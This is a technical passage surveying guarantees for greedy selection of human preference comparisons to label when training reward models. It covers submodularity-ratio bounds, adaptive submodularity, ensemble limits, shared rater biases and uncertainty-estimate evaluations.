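Das and Kempe prove that $\gamma$ is at least the smallest eigenvalue found among the correlation matrices of all groups of $2k$ noisy labels. For a correlation matrix $C$, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that a weighted sum of the labels can have when each label is rescaled to have variance 1 and the squared weights add up to 1.

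To see why, let $b$ be the vector of covariances between the rescaled labels and a target of variance 1. The labels' separate variance reductions add up to $b^\top b$, and their joint reduction is $b^\top C^{-1} b$, which is at most $b^\top b/\lambda_{\min}$. If some labels are already in the set, the same argument applies to the part of each remaining label that the chosen labels can't predict. When these parts are rescaled to variance 1, the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix is at least $\lambda_{\min}$.

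For the three-response pool, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.34, which gives a guarantee of 29 per cent. If a second rater could also supply label A, the two copies would have a correlation of 0.95, so the smallest eigenvalue would be below 0.05 and the guarantee would fall below 5 per cent. But $\gamma$ would still be 0.43, because the two copies are substitutes and their separate gains add up to almost twice their joint gain.

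The eigenvalue bound is weak here because it doesn't depend on the target. A small eigenvalue means that some labels nearly cancel when combined. This harms greedy selection only if the target depends on the small remainder, as in Miller's dataset, where the target was the small difference between two large features. When two raters judge the same pair, the difference between their labels is noise that predicts nothing. A pool of model outputs is likely to contain many close paraphrases, so its smallest eigenvalue will often be tiny even if greedy selection works well. Finding the smallest eigenvalue over all groups of $2k$ labels is also NP-hard. The eigenvalue for the entire pool is easy to compute but even lower.

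### Bounds that depend on the noise

Rating noise limits how nearly labels can cancel. Bogunovic, Zhao and Cevher (2018), in *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives*, give a bound for variance reduction in a Gaussian process. If every label has noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a noise-free value with prior variance at most $v$, then

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + v} = \frac{1}{1+s}, \qquad s = \frac{v}{\sigma^2}.$$

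Here $s$ is the signal-to-noise ratio of a label. The bound doesn't depend on the pool's size, the budget or the number of near-copies.

To prove the bound, let $b$ now hold the covariances between the target and the labels in $S$, given the labels in $L$. Noise contributes at least $\sigma^2$ to the variance of the labels in every direction, so together the labels reduce the target's variance by at most $b^\top b/\sigma^2$. Each label's variance is at most $\sigma^2 + v$, so the separate reductions add up to at least $b^\top b/(\sigma^2 + v)$. Dividing gives the bound. The bound holds for each target, so it also holds for a sum over targets, including the total variance of the weights in a last-layer reward model.

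The bound on $\gamma$ holds because it concerns only the sum of the gains, but Bogunovic and colleagues derive it from a stronger claim that is false. They argue that every label's gain is at least this fraction of its gain when added to any larger set. Their own proof that variance reduction isn't submodular contradicts this, because it uses a point that removes no variance when measured alone but removes some when measured after another point.

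The guarantee is stronger when the labels are noisier. For the careful labels A and B, $s$ is 20 and the bound guarantees less than 5 per cent. Real comparisons are much noisier. When two responses are evenly matched, a rater's choice under the Bradley-Terry model carries as much information as a real-valued label with noise variance 4. If the reward difference has a prior variance of 1, then $s = 0.25$, $\gamma$ is at least 0.8 and the guarantee is 55 per cent. This is only approximate for actual choices, since their posterior isn't Gaussian. If all three labels in the three-response example have noise variance 4, its ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.80, and greedy selection finds the best pair.

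Two other bounds concern A-optimality, the objective of minimising the total posterior variance of a model's parameters. Bian and colleagues' bound depends on $N$, the largest eigenvalue of $\sum_e z_e z_e^\top$ over the pool, where $z_e$ is the difference in features for comparison $e$. The bound in Chamon and Ribeiro's *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (2017) depends on the budget instead. The table applies all three bounds to a last-layer reward model with 4,096 weights, 20,000 comparisons and a budget of 500. It assumes feature differences of length 1 and independent weights with equal prior variance.

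| Bound | $\gamma$ is at least | Guarantee at $s = 0.25$ | Guarantee at $s = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | $1/\big(N(1 + sN)\big)$ | at most 8.8% | at most 0.2% |
| Chamon and Ribeiro | $1/(1 + 2ks)$ | 0.4% | 0.005% |
| Bogunovic and colleagues | $1/(1+s)$ | 55% | 4.7% |

The figures for Bian and colleagues' guarantee assume that the comparisons spread evenly over all 4,096 directions. This gives $N$ its smallest possible value, about 4.9. If a tenth of the total squared length lies in one direction, $N$ is at least 2,000, and the guarantee at $s = 0.25$ drops to about one part in a million.

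Using a separate ratio for each step raises Chamon and Ribeiro's bound from 0.4 per cent to about 4 per cent. It is still low because they bound a stricter quantity, the ratio between a single label's gain when added to a smaller set and its gain when added to a larger one. Their result also applies when the developer can repeat a measurement. In their example, with 40 measurements, 20 parameters and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, they guarantee 10 per cent of the optimum. Bian and colleagues' bound gives 0.00025 per cent in the same example, because it has to treat every possible repeat as a separate item in the pool.

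As the labels become noisier, the guarantees from Chamon and Ribeiro and from Bogunovic and colleagues approach 63 per cent. Bian and colleagues' lower bound on $\gamma$ never exceeds $1/N$, so their guarantee stays below 19 per cent in this setting. Chamon and Ribeiro find the approach to 63 per cent reassuring, because careful selection matters most when measurements are noisy. They argue that when measurements are precise, most designs do about equally well unless the measurements are highly correlated. This is plausible for their simulations, which have only 20 unknown parameters. But with 500 labels and 4,096 weights, most directions remain unmeasured no matter how precise the labels are, so the choice of labels still matters.

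Their bound also requires targets that together determine every parameter. The proof uses the smallest eigenvalue of $H^\top H$, where the rows of $H$ are the targets, and this eigenvalue is zero for a single target. For the single target $r_1 - r_3$, the printed formula would imply that a label's gain can never exceed its initial value. This is false, because label B's gain rises from 0.476 to 1.342 once A is in the set.

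Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2017), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, extend Das and Kempe's approach to other models, including logistic regression, which has the same likelihood as the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that $\gamma \ge m/M$, where $m$ and $M$ are lower and upper limits on how sharply the log-likelihood curves. The theorem covers choosing which features a model should use once the labels are known, not choosing which comparisons to label. They also show that ranking items by their individual scores and taking the top $k$ guarantees only $\gamma/k$ of the optimal value, which is 0.16 per cent for a budget of $k = 500$ and $\gamma = 0.8$.

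### How close greedy selection comes in practice

The most direct test is to compare greedy selection with the true optimum on problems small enough for exhaustive search. Das and Kempe did this for linear regression, choosing two to eight features that together best predict a target. Mathematically this is the same problem as choosing labels to predict one reward. They used three datasets:

- Boston house prices, with 15 features and 516 observations
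- life expectancy in 65 countries, with 29 World Bank indicators
- simulated data with 29 features whose correlations were 0.6, averaged over 20 runs

Greedy selection was optimal or nearly optimal on all three datasets, much better than the guarantee. On the two real datasets, $\gamma$ was above 0.2 but mostly below 0.4, and a $\gamma$ of 0.4 guarantees only about 33 per cent of the optimal value. $\gamma$ was still a better predictor than the eigenvalues, which were close to zero on the real datasets because some features were almost copies of each other. On the simulated data, the smallest eigenvalue was about 0.11, while $\gamma$ was close to 1.

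Das and Kempe then narrowed the gap by excluding some sets from the minimum. Suppose adding a whole set of further labels would raise the current score by at most 20 per cent. If the proof uses that set, the greedy solution must already have at least $1/1.2$, or 83 per cent, of the best score, so the set can be excluded even if its ratio is low. With such sets excluded, $\gamma$ was between 0.8 and 1.74. For house prices, it rose from 0.9 with two features to 1.74 with eight.

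Bian and colleagues ran a similar test for A-optimality, using 14 data points from the Boston dataset and sets of 12 simulated points. Greedy selection was again nearly optimal, and the ratio they measured along the greedy path was close to 1. Chamon and Ribeiro tried a problem closer to human labelling, choosing which of 1,620 films a new user should rate so that a system can predict their other ratings. They compared greedy selection with random selection instead of the optimum. The average error with greedy selection was 2.3 for ten films and below 1.8 for 35 or more. With random selection it stayed between 2.8 and 3.3, even with 50 films.

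Real data can violate submodularity. Qian and Singer (2019), in *Fast Parallel Algorithms for Statistical Subset Selection Problems*, measured one feature's gain when it was added to random sets of 100 others, and found that the gains did not steadily diminish. They also show that a popular shortcut, adding large batches of items that score well individually, can do arbitrarily badly on some objectives even when $\gamma$ is bounded, although the ordinary greedy algorithm keeps its guarantee. They prove that a modified shortcut works for regression and A-optimality, but with a weaker guarantee of about $1 - e^{-\gamma^4}$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, that is 34 per cent of the optimum, compared with 55 per cent for ordinary greedy.

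In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated $\gamma$ for prompts built from short instructions. They compared the value of adding instructions separately and together, and got a $\gamma$ of about 1. They note that this estimate can only be too high, because their sample may have missed rarer, worse pairs.

### Why a small gap is not a guarantee

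The same problem affects any attempt to measure $\gamma$ on a large pool. The ratio is a minimum, so a single group of complementary labels can determine it. A pool of 20,000 labels contains about 200 million pairs. If only one of them is strongly complementary, a random test of a million pairs will miss it 99.5 per cent of the time. Good results on 14 or 30 items don't show that $\gamma$ is high on a large pool of comparisons either, because such a pool contains many chains like A and B, which general regression data may not.

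The upper bound for a specific pool fails when labels are complementary, but a developer who knows $\gamma$ can correct it by dividing the $k$ largest gains by $\gamma$ before adding them to the current score, as a lemma by Bian and colleagues shows. After label X, the corrected bound for the three-response pool is 1.82, almost exactly the variance that A and B remove. But this requires the true $\gamma$. The noise bound guarantees only that $\gamma$ is at least 0.048, and using that value gives an upper bound of 12.5, which is useless because the target's variance is 2.

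Other upper bounds on the best score don't need submodularity. Variance reduction is monotone, so no set can do better than the whole pool. In the example, labelling the whole pool removes 1.824, so the greedy pair's 0.785 is at least 43 per cent of the best score. This bound works well for three labels, but it will usually be loose when the budget covers only 500 of 20,000.

Allowing fractions of a label, as for information gain, gives a tighter bound. Giving a label a share $\pi \le 1$ divides its noise variance by $\pi$. For a linear Gaussian model, the posterior variance is a convex function of the shares, so a solver can find its minimum, which is a lower bound on the variance left by any set of $k$ whole labels. In the three-response example, the solution gives full shares to A and B, the pair that greedy selection missed, so the bound is exact.

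The drawback is computing time. Bian and colleagues solved a relaxation of this kind as a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem. With 250 data points and 120 features, solving it took 3,884 seconds, against 10.6 seconds for greedy selection, and the greedy solutions were at least about as good as the sets they derived from the relaxation. For larger pools, a developer could use the Frank-Wolfe method, which gives a valid bound even if they stop it early, because a convex function never falls below its tangent plane.

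### Selection aimed at chosen targets

Complementary labels matter most when the developer cares about only a few predictions, a setting Hübotter and colleagues call transductive active learning. Their convergence proof assumes submodularity, which rules out complementary labels. The proof's guarantee also applies only in the long run, so a selection rule can meet it and still waste most of a small labelling budget.

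The three-response example shows this if several raters can supply each label. With a single target, their entropy and variance rules make the same choices. When the target's remaining variance is $v$ and the developer has bought only copies of X, another copy reduces the variance by $v^2/(6 + v)$. A first copy of A or B reduces it by $v^2/(6.4 + v)$, which is always slightly less, so both rules choose X every time.

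The variance still tends to zero, so the long-run conclusion holds here even though the assumption behind it fails. But it takes 30 copies of X to lower the variance to 0.18, and one copy each of A and B would have done the same. The 30 greedy labels still score well on the objective, with 92 per cent of the best possible reduction, but they leave about 14 times as much variance as 15 copies each of A and B would have.

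Adding more targets can prevent this failure. Hübotter and colleagues show that when every point that can be labelled is also a target, the entropy rule chooses the label that carries the most information about its own noise-free value. So if the developer adds $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_3$ to the targets, the rule picks A and B first, as greedy selection for information gain about all the rewards does. But if every comparison in a large pool is a target, the rule no longer favours the predictions the developer cared about.

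## What changes when the reward model is a trained network

The guarantees so far assume numerical labels with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian posterior, fixed features, raters who err independently, and uncertainties that the developer can calculate exactly. A reward model trained on human comparisons violates all of these assumptions to some degree. This weakens the guarantees for both variance reduction and information gain, but more so for variance reduction.

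### Answers that change the value of the next label

The value of a label depends on earlier answers in a Bradley-Terry model, but not in a Gaussian process. A Bradley-Terry comparison that the first response wins with probability $p$ has a weight of $p(1-p)$, and each answer changes the estimates of $p$ for the remaining comparisons. A developer who waits for each answer before choosing the next comparison can therefore pick one whose outcome is still uncertain.

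Suppose a new response has a reward of $-9$, $-3$, 3 or 9, each equally likely, and raters can compare it with known responses at $-6$, 0 and 6. The developer could first compare it with the response at 0, then with the one at 6 if it wins or the one at $-6$ if it loses. These two labels provide 1.10 nats of information on average. The best pair of comparisons chosen in advance, such as those with the responses at 0 and 6, provides 0.85 nats. If the new response loses to the one at 0, it will almost certainly lose to the one at 6, so the second label adds almost no information.

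Information gain for a batch chosen in advance is an average over all possible answers, and the general proof shows it is still submodular under Bradley-Terry. Greedy selection is therefore still guaranteed to get at least 63 per cent of the information in the best fixed batch. The guarantee doesn't cover comparison with the best plan that chooses each question using earlier answers.

*Adaptive Submodularity* gives a condition under which it does. Let $\psi$ be the labels collected so far together with their answers, and let $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ be the expected gain from label $e$ given those answers. An objective is adaptive submodular if

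$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \ge \Delta(e \mid \psi') \quad \text{whenever } \psi' \text{ contains all the answers in } \psi.$$

If these expected gains are also never negative, the greedy algorithm that waits for each answer before making its next choice achieves an average score at least $1 - 1/e$ times that of the best adaptive plan with the same budget.

Some objectives in Gaussian models meet this condition. In one of the paper's applications, sensors fail at random, and the algorithm learns whether each one worked before it chooses the next. The same result applies when raters skip some comparisons independently and for reasons unrelated to the rewards. The greedy algorithm can then replace a skipped comparison and keep the 63 per cent guarantee for Gaussian information gain.

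With noisy choices, information gain generally fails the condition, even when the information is about all the parameters. Suppose the first response in a comparison is better by 3 with probability 0.95 and worse by 3 with probability 0.05. The first rater's label provides 0.12 nats. If that rater prefers the first response, as expected, a second rater's label adds only 0.007 nats. But if the first rater prefers the second response, the two possibilities become about equally likely, and the second rater's label adds 0.50 nats.

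The surprising answer has a probability of only 9 per cent, so the second label adds 0.05 nats on average, less than the first. Gains therefore diminish for a fixed batch, but adaptive submodularity requires them to diminish after every possible answer. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) notes the same limit when people rank several items at a time, where greedily chosen questions are not necessarily within a constant factor of the best adaptive plan. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives an advertising example in which some models of how information spreads are submodular for fixed sets but not adaptive submodular.

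Greedy selection can still work well without this property. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) identifies problems in which greedy selection provides near-maximal information even if the noise is persistent, meaning that a repeated question gets the same wrong answer. The result requires the possible answers to remain sufficiently distinguishable despite the noise. Otherwise, greedy selection can fail to choose informative labels. This is a concern for comparisons, because raters choose almost at random between responses of nearly equal quality.

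Greedy selection can fail much more severely when the developer wants to know only which class the true hypothesis belongs to. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, construct problems with $n$ hypotheses in which greedily maximizing information about the class needs on the order of $n/\ln n$ times as many labels as the best plan. This happens because the labels are complementary, meaning that together they give more information about the class than the sum of what each gives alone. The result doesn't apply when greedy selection maximizes information about all the parameters.

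Golovin and colleagues also ran a test that resembles preference labelling. Simulated people chose one lottery from each pair, with probabilities given by the same logistic function as in Bradley-Terry, and each method selected questions to identify which of four economic theories generated the choices. Entropy sampling did significantly worse than random questions. Information gain did better than random, and an approximation to their own objective did better still. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than that objective.

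Developers usually select comparisons in rounds and use the current reward model to estimate $p$. They multiply each comparison vector $z_e$ by the square root of its estimated weight $p(1-p)$. The scaled vectors stay fixed during the round, so the log determinant is submodular and the guarantee holds for that round's approximate objective. The estimates can be poor early on. If the model predicts equal rewards but the true difference is 3, the estimated weight is 5.5 times the true weight.

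Many implementations drop the weights. *RewardUQ* does this because the weights change whenever the model does, which would require recomputing the whole sum over past comparisons. If every $p$ lies between 0.05 and 0.95, the true weights lie between 0.0475 and 0.25, so replacing them all with 0.25 overstates the information in any set by at most a factor of 5.3. A set chosen greedily without weights is therefore guaranteed at least $0.19 \times 63$ per cent, or about 12 per cent, of the best weighted information gain. This guarantee is weak, and it becomes weaker if some comparisons have more certain outcomes.

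### An ensemble for which single labels are useless

A network's posterior isn't Gaussian either, and developers often use an ensemble in its place. Suppose a developer has an ensemble of four reward models, knows that exactly one is right, and considers each equally likely to be the right one. Each model predicts with certainty whether a rater will prefer the first response (1) or the second (0) in each of three comparisons. Raters can label comparisons 1 and 2 but not comparison 3, which is the target.

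| Member | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The target is the exclusive-or of the two labels, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This is Krause and Guestrin's example of two coin flips, recast as an ensemble. The members' predictions of the target have a variance of 0.25. A label on either comparison alone leaves two members that disagree about the target, so the variance stays at 0.25. Labels on both comparisons leave one member, and the variance drops to 0.

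The separate reductions add up to 0 but the joint reduction is 0.25, so the submodularity ratio $\gamma$ is 0 and there is no guarantee. If the pool contains enough other labels that each reduce the variance slightly, the greedy algorithm can use its whole budget on them.

Here $\gamma$ stays at 0 even with rating noise, although noise gave a positive lower bound on $\gamma$ for Gaussian processes. If each answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each label alone still removes nothing, while both together remove 0.10.

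In a Gaussian model, labels that each have zero covariance with the target reveal nothing about it, even together. In this ensemble, two such labels can be informative together, because covariances don't capture dependence among three quantities at once. A developer could restore the earlier bounds by applying the Gaussian formula to the covariances of the members' predictions. But according to that formula, the two labels together would remove no uncertainty about the target, so even an exhaustive search based on it would miss their value.

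Selecting outputs for information gain about which member is right avoids the problem. Each label rules out half the remaining members and provides $\ln 2$ nats. The answers are independent given the right member, so the objective is submodular. If the members predict probabilities instead of certain answers, the gain from a first label is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. This gain is large when the members confidently disagree.

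The drawback is that this objective gives no extra weight to labels that matter to the target. An example from Golovin and colleagues can be translated into an ensemble of 100 equally likely members, where each member has one label that reveals whether it is right. Ninety-nine members make the same prediction about the target and the other makes a different one, so the label for that one member settles the target. But all the labels initially provide the same amount of information about the members, so the greedy algorithm may need about 50 labels on average if it breaks ties badly.

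Their fix is an objective called equivalence class edge cutting. The developer draws an edge between every two members that disagree about the target and weights it by the product of their probabilities. A label cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two members, and the score is the total weight of the edges cut. In the exclusive-or example there are four edges, each with weight $1/16$. The first label cuts three of them and the second cuts the last, so the gains fall from 0.1875 to 0.0625.

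This objective is adaptive submodular. Golovin and colleagues prove that, on average, greedy selection needs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many labels as the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely member. For 100 equally likely members, this factor is about 10.

*Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) discusses the same objective for neural networks and limits the near-optimality result to noise-free answers. Golovin and colleagues can include noise by copying each hypothesis once for every possible pattern of errors. For 500 comparisons this could mean $2^{500}$ copies of each hypothesis, so they also propose a faster approximation.

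### The ceiling of ln K

An ensemble also limits how much information the labels can appear to provide. With $K$ equally likely members, the initial uncertainty about which one is right is $\ln K$ nats, and no set of labels can remove more than that. The limit is 1.39 nats for four members and 4.61 nats for the 100 members used in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*.

If the members predict every label with certainty, seven well-chosen comparisons can single out one of 100. All remaining gains are then zero, so in a batch of 500 the algorithm picks the other 493 labels arbitrarily. Less confident members keep the gains positive for longer. But greedy gains never rise for a submodular objective, so with $K$ members the $i$-th gain is at most $\ln K / i$. For 100 members, the 500th label adds at most about 0.009 nats. If the developer estimates gains by sampling answers, an error of 0.005 nats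 could easily change the order of the candidates.

The ensemble sets the ceiling, which has little to do with how much raters could teach a reward model. Five hundred comparisons can provide up to 347 nats, and an ensemble would need $2^{500}$ members to represent that much. More labels may therefore still be useful when the objective is near its ceiling.

One fix is to choose smaller batches and retrain the members after each one. If the developer again treats the new members as equally likely, the ceiling applies to each batch instead of the whole budget. Another fix is to fit a Gaussian distribution to the members' predictions. This removes the ceiling, but the predictions of 100 members can vary in at most 99 independent directions, and the Gaussian misses exclusive-or patterns.

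### Features that change between rounds

Even a perfect posterior for the current network may be out of date after training. The last-layer formula for information gain requires each comparison's vector $z_e$ to stay fixed. When the developer trains the whole network, these vectors change, and so do all the covariances that variance reduction depends on. The greedy guarantee therefore covers only one round at a time, as it does for Vu and colleagues' method.

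Suppose two comparisons have perpendicular vectors and each has a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, so together they provide 3.04 nats. If training then makes their vectors identical, they provide only 1.86 nats under the new features. A set that was nearly optimal when the developer bought the labels may therefore be highly redundant for the final model. Small changes do less harm, because greedy selection is robust to modest proportional errors in the gains, but the developer can't know how far the features will move until the model has been trained on the labels.

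Freezing the network and training only a new last layer removes this problem. The feature vectors stay fixed, so the log determinant remains the same submodular function over several rounds. However, the model can no longer learn new features. If the frozen network gives two responses the same feature vector, the last layer will give them the same reward, however many labels it is trained on.

The choice of frozen network makes a large difference. *RewardUQ* compared two methods that keep the network frozen with two that change its internal representation during training. The frozen methods did worse when they started from Qwen 3, a general-purpose language model. They improved significantly when they started from a Skywork model already trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from a trained reward model is a good option for a developer who wants to refine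 an existing one, but less so for a developer who needs labels because no good reward model exists yet.

A very wide network gives a fixed kernel without freezing anything. Near its initial weights $\theta_0$, a network's reward for an output $x$ is approximately linear in the weights:

$$r_\theta(x) \approx r_{\theta_0}(x) + \nabla r_{\theta_0}(x)^\top (\theta - \theta_0).$$

With a suitable scaling, each weight moves less to fit the data as the network gets wider, so the approximation becomes exact in the limit of infinite width. The gradient $\nabla r_{\theta_0}(x)$ then works like a fixed feature vector, and the earlier results for last-layer models apply to the whole network. The inner product of two such gradients, called the neural tangent kernel, replaces the covariance function of a Gaussian process.

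Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, base a selection rule for DPO on this idea. In DPO, the language model's own probabilities define an implicit reward, which is proportional to the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to produce an output than a reference model is. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt, let $g$ be the difference between the gradients of their implicit rewards. The rule selects the pair with the largest

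$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs already selected. Lin and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently wide, fully connected network, the error in any predicted reward difference is, with high probability, at most a multiple of this quantity plus a small constant. So the rule asks raters about the pairs where the error could be largest.

The 63 per cent guarantee also applies within each batch. Lin and colleagues add the new $gg^\top$ to $V$ after each choice, before making the next, and keep the gradients fixed until the batch is complete. By the determinant formula for last-layer models, this is exactly greedy selection for $\ln\det V$. The procedure requires a prior term $\lambda I$ in $V$, which the formula in the paper's main text omits. In their experiments, a batch contains 50 pairs and each vector has 8,192 entries, so $V$ would not be invertible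 without this term.

Between batches they retrain the language model and recompute the gradients of all pairs, including those already labelled. Vu and colleagues keep the old gradients instead. Recomputing them shows more accurately what the current model has learned from its labels, but the rounds together still don't form one submodular problem, because the developer chose the earlier pairs using different gradients.

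Recomputing the gradients also shows how far the method is from the theory, since they would hardly change in the limit of infinite width. An infinitely wide network of this kind doesn't learn new features, although learning them is much of the reason for training a whole network. Lin and colleagues prove their result for fully connected networks and argue separately that it extends to transformers, the type of network used in language models.

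The rule also departs from the theorem by using gradients only for a small set of added weights, a common way to make training less computationally demanding. It compresses these gradients by random projection, which approximately preserves their inner products. More seriously, Lin and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so without this step the rule would favour short responses. But the theorem's error bound depends on the original lengths, so it doesn't apply to the scaled version. The rule also leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. Lin and colleagues' experimental results still favour the rule, but the theorem can't explain why.

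### Biases that raters share

The proof for information gain assumes that answers are independent once the model's parameters are known. This fails if raters share a bias that the model leaves out, such as a preference for long answers. Let $r_1$ be the true difference in quality between a long response and a short one, and let $b$ be the shared bias towards length. Raters can supply two labels:

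$$y_1 = r_1 + b + \text{noise}, \qquad y_2 = b + \text{noise}.$$

Label $y_2$ could come from comparing two responses with the same content, one of them padded. Let $r_1$ and $b$ be independent with variance 1, and let the noise variance be 0.1.

The label $y_2$ alone provides no information about $r_1$. The label $y_1$ alone provides 0.32 nats, because a high score might be due to quality or length. Once $y_1$ is in the set, $y_2$ adds 0.59 nats, because the developer can use it to subtract the bias. The contribution of $y_2$ grows when $y_1$ is added, so information gain about $r_1$ is not submodular. Variance reduction is not submodular either, since the contribution of $y_2$ rises from 0 to 0.36.

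If the developer leaves $b$ out of the model, the two labels' errors seem independent and information gain looks submodular again, but the calculated uncertainty is far too low. Suppose ten raters each supply their own version of $y_1$. A model without $b$ gives $r_1$ a posterior variance of 0.01, but the true expected squared error is 0.99, because averaging over raters doesn't remove a bias they all share.

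Treating $b$ as another parameter solves this. Given both $r_1$ and $b$, the answers are independent, so information gain about the pair is submodular. Label $y_2$ now provides 1.20 nats alone and 0.92 after $y_1$. However, the objective also counts information about $b$ that doesn't help estimate $r_1$. Suppose an expert could report $r_1$ without the bias but with noise variance 0.5. That label provides 0.55 nats, all of it about $r_1$, but the greedy algorithm would rank it below $y_2$, even though $y_2$ alone provides no information about $r_1$.

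Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016) study this structure in general in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*. In their setting, the target depends on a hidden cause, and the answers are independent given the cause but not given the target. For example, a doctor wants to choose a treatment, and test results are independent given the patient's condition, but several conditions may call for the same treatment. They note that greedily choosing tests by information gain about the target can perform arbitrarily poorly here.

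They extend edge cutting to noisy answers by reducing an edge's weight instead of removing it. To set the reduction, they compare each answer's likelihood under a hypothesis with that of the most probable answer under the same hypothesis, then subtract a correction so that a test whose result is pure noise scores zero. Just multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the likelihood of the answer doesn't work well. In one of their examples, this gives a test whose result is a coin flip an expected reduction of 0.18, but a noise-free test only 0.112.

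Their guarantee bounds how many labels the method needs to reach a given error rate, relative to how many the best plan would need to reach a lower one. It requires yes-or-no answers, and the chance that an answer is wrong can't depend on the hidden cause. The Bradley-Terry model violates this second condition, because it assumes raters make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. The method also has to list every possible cause, which is practical for a few hundred but not for every setting of a neural network's weights.

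### How well the uncertainty estimates identify errors

All of these objectives use probabilities from an approximate posterior. If the posterior is inaccurate, the 63 per cent guarantee still holds for the calculated score, but that score may be only weakly related to the true information gain.

*Adaptive Submodularity* shows that the adaptive greedy algorithm tolerates some error in the probabilities. For example, if the developer's probability for every possible outcome is between half and twice the true one, the algorithm is still guaranteed 22 per cent of the best adaptive plan's score. But the guarantee requires an adaptive submodular objective whose score for a given outcome doesn't depend on the probabilities, which rules out information gain. Nobody knows the true posterior of a large network well enough to check that the developer's probabilities are within those bounds, either.

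The alternative is to test whether the estimates are high where the reward model makes mistakes. *RewardUQ* tested four methods:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared frozen one
- an ensemble in which each member has its own small set of trainable weights inside the language model
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network in repeated runs and measures how much the predictions vary
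- a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the last layer's weights using the curvature of the log posterior at its peak

The researchers trained the models on three preference datasets with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench. They counted a prediction as confident if the uncertainty intervals of the two rewards did not overlap. Their ranking score rises with the number of confident correct predictions and falls with the number of confident mistakes.

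The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three datasets. The scores improved less and less as the models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. The Laplace approximation is therefore a reasonable default if a good frozen reward model is available, but a developer should test it on held-out comparisons first.

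The methods looked better on calibration, but the measure is easy to satisfy. For the two models examined in detail, the predicted upper and lower bounds on the preference probabilities had an average error below 0.01. The measure penalises only bounds that exclude the observed frequency, so a method that always gave bounds of 0 and 1 would score perfectly and be useless for choosing labels.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) used a more direct test on three preference datasets. It compared the reward model's errors on the predictions to which each method assigned the lowest uncertainty with its errors on a random sample. Dropout and deep ensembles generally did better than the random baseline, so their uncertainty estimates contain some information about errors, but the results were inconsistent across datasets and measures. The paper's own method did best in this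 comparison.

Both tests are about finding predictions that are safe to trust, but greedy selection depends on finding the comparisons whose labels would improve the model most.

The intervals in *RewardUQ* also describe each reward separately, whereas the value of a comparison depends on the uncertainty of the difference. Suppose two rewards each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. Their difference has a variance of 0.02. If the predicted rewards differ by 1, the difference is about seven standard deviations from zero, so the response with the higher predicted reward is almost certain to be better under the model. But intervals of one standard deviation around the two rewards overlap, so the test counts the prediction as unconfident. The researchers also chose not to test whether any of these estimates help in later training.

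## Experiments that score the reward model

A researcher can test a selection method by training a reward model on the outputs it selects, once people have labelled them, and measuring the reward model's accuracy. These experiments show whether an objective selects outputs that are useful to label, but they don't test the 63 per cent guarantee, because none of them computes the best possible score on the objective.

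On a small pool, a researcher could easily measure how close greedy selection comes to the best set by calculating the information gain of every possible set. With 20 comparisons and a budget of four, there are only 4,845. Training a last-layer reward model on each one would also show whether sets with more information produce more accurate models. The published experiments instead compare whole methods, which often differ in their objectives and uncertainty estimates as well as in how they search for a set. A method's margin over random selection doesn't show how close it comes to the best set, because random selection may itself be far from the best set or, if most sets are about equally good, close to it.

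### Joint and individual scores

The clearest test of the greedy step comes from image classification. *BatchBALD* compared two ways of choosing images to label, using the same kind of network and the same measure of information. One method built each batch greedily by joint information gain, and the other took the images with the highest individual information gains. The images already had labels, but the researchers revealed only those of the images a method chose.

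On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers started with 20 labelled images and added ten at a time. The greedy method needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and the ranking needed 120. For 95 per cent accuracy the figures were 200 and 250. On CINIC-10, with a pool of 160,000 photographs, the greedy method needed 1,170 labels to reach 59 per cent accuracy, and the ranking needed 1,330.

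Redundancy hurt the ranking most. When the pool held three slightly different copies of every digit, the ranking did worse than random selection, while the greedy method still did well. The ranking also failed to beat random selection on a 47-class set of letters and digits, where the greedy method beat both.

An appendix to the paper extends the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee from one batch to the whole sequence of batches, under idealised conditions. The argument relies on the assumption that the information gained from a label, given the answers raters actually gave, is never more than the average over all the answers they could have given. This can be false, because a surprising answer from one rater can make a second rater's label more informative than average.

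Joint information gain also takes a long time to compute. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on a pool of 10,000 items, ranking took 0.2 seconds, while the greedy method took 566 seconds to choose ten items and more than eight hours to choose 500. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents a faster approximation to the joint score for large batches.

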